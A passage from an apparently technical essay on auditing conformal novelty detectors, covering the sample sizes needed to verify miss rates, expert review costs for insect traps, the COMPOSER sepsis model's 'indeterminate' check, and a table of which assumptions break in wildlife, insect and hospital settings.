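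| Chance that a detector with a 5% miss rate passes | about 24% | about 81% |

A stricter limit requires a larger sample. To confirm a limit of 5% for a detector that misses only 2%, the team needs about 21,600 unflagged insects at α = 1%. If the detector misses exactly 5%, the team would need to sample nearly the whole catch to confirm that limit.

The time needed depends on what the expert has to decide. Szczygieł and colleagues used software that grouped similar images, and needed about 30 person-hours to check the order (beetle, fly, moth and so on) of all 81,818 detections, or little more than a second each. They report that sorting beetles into species took considerably longer. At one minute per insect, 15,100 identifications would take about 250 hours.

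For moths in trap photographs, the audit would fail for a different reason. If experts can name only 38% of them, about 9,300 of the 15,100 would remain undecided, while the audit allows ten aliens. The team would have to keep specimens, and for cryptic species it would also need DNA. Three frames of one antelope are one observation, so the team should also sample visits at random, and count visits, instead of frames.

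An audit's results may not hold outside the period it samples. The Epic model's alarm rate changed within three weeks, so an audit from the winter of 2019 would have been of little use for judging the model in April.

### A conformal check in a working hospital

Among applications of these methods, COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, is the closest to routine use. Its conformal step, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), compares each patient's data with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the data fit neither set, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

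Over more than 6 million windows from two health systems, the check rejected roughly 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. It is hard to say what the rejected windows have in common. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a 2025 paper on a later version, explains that rejections can come from data-entry errors as well as from unfamiliar cases. Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference sets using criteria such as how much missing data to tolerate, instead of drawing them at random. That is a sensible way to control the rejection rate, but the rank argument behind conformal p-values requires reference data that are exchangeable with new nominal inputs.

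In every patient group, the model raised at least one alert for more than 90% of patients with sepsis, a miss rate of under 10% for a condition in its training data. Measuring how many unfamiliar patients pass the check unnoticed would require an independent judgment of which patients were unfamiliar. The test on later patients found no loss of accuracy, but it covered August 2019 to February 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic sharply changed hospital populations.

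Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, then followed COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER sent nurses about 235 alerts a month. During the five months with alerts, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted from the preceding two years (95% interval for the reduction, 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points). The study was not randomised and did not examine how alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. These outcomes matter most to a hospital, but they do not provide a guaranteed and audited miss rate for new kinds of patient.

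### Assumptions against settings

"Broken" means that at least one record contradicts the assumption in that setting, but it may still hold at some sites or in some seasons.

| Assumption | Wildlife cameras | Insect traps | Hospital sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference sample | Broken: 5 of 500 checked images were empty | Unknown: cryptic species would escape a check by eye | Unknown: the records contain no check for unfamiliar patients |
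| Stable nominal data | Broken: 93.7% accuracy at familiar sites, 69.2% at new ones | Broken: numbers and species change within 5.2 km | Broken: alerts rose from 9% to 21% of patients |
| Independent inputs | Broken: bursts of the same animal | Broken: insects stay for many photographs | Broken: about 12 or more windows per patient |
| Fixed alien distribution | Unknown: the species mix shifts, but nobody tracked new species separately | Unknown: 22% of classes in one survey were absent the year before | Broken: COVID-19 |
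| Usable upper bound on α | Unknown | Broken for moths: experts could not name 62% | Unknown |
| No adversary | Met | Met | Met |
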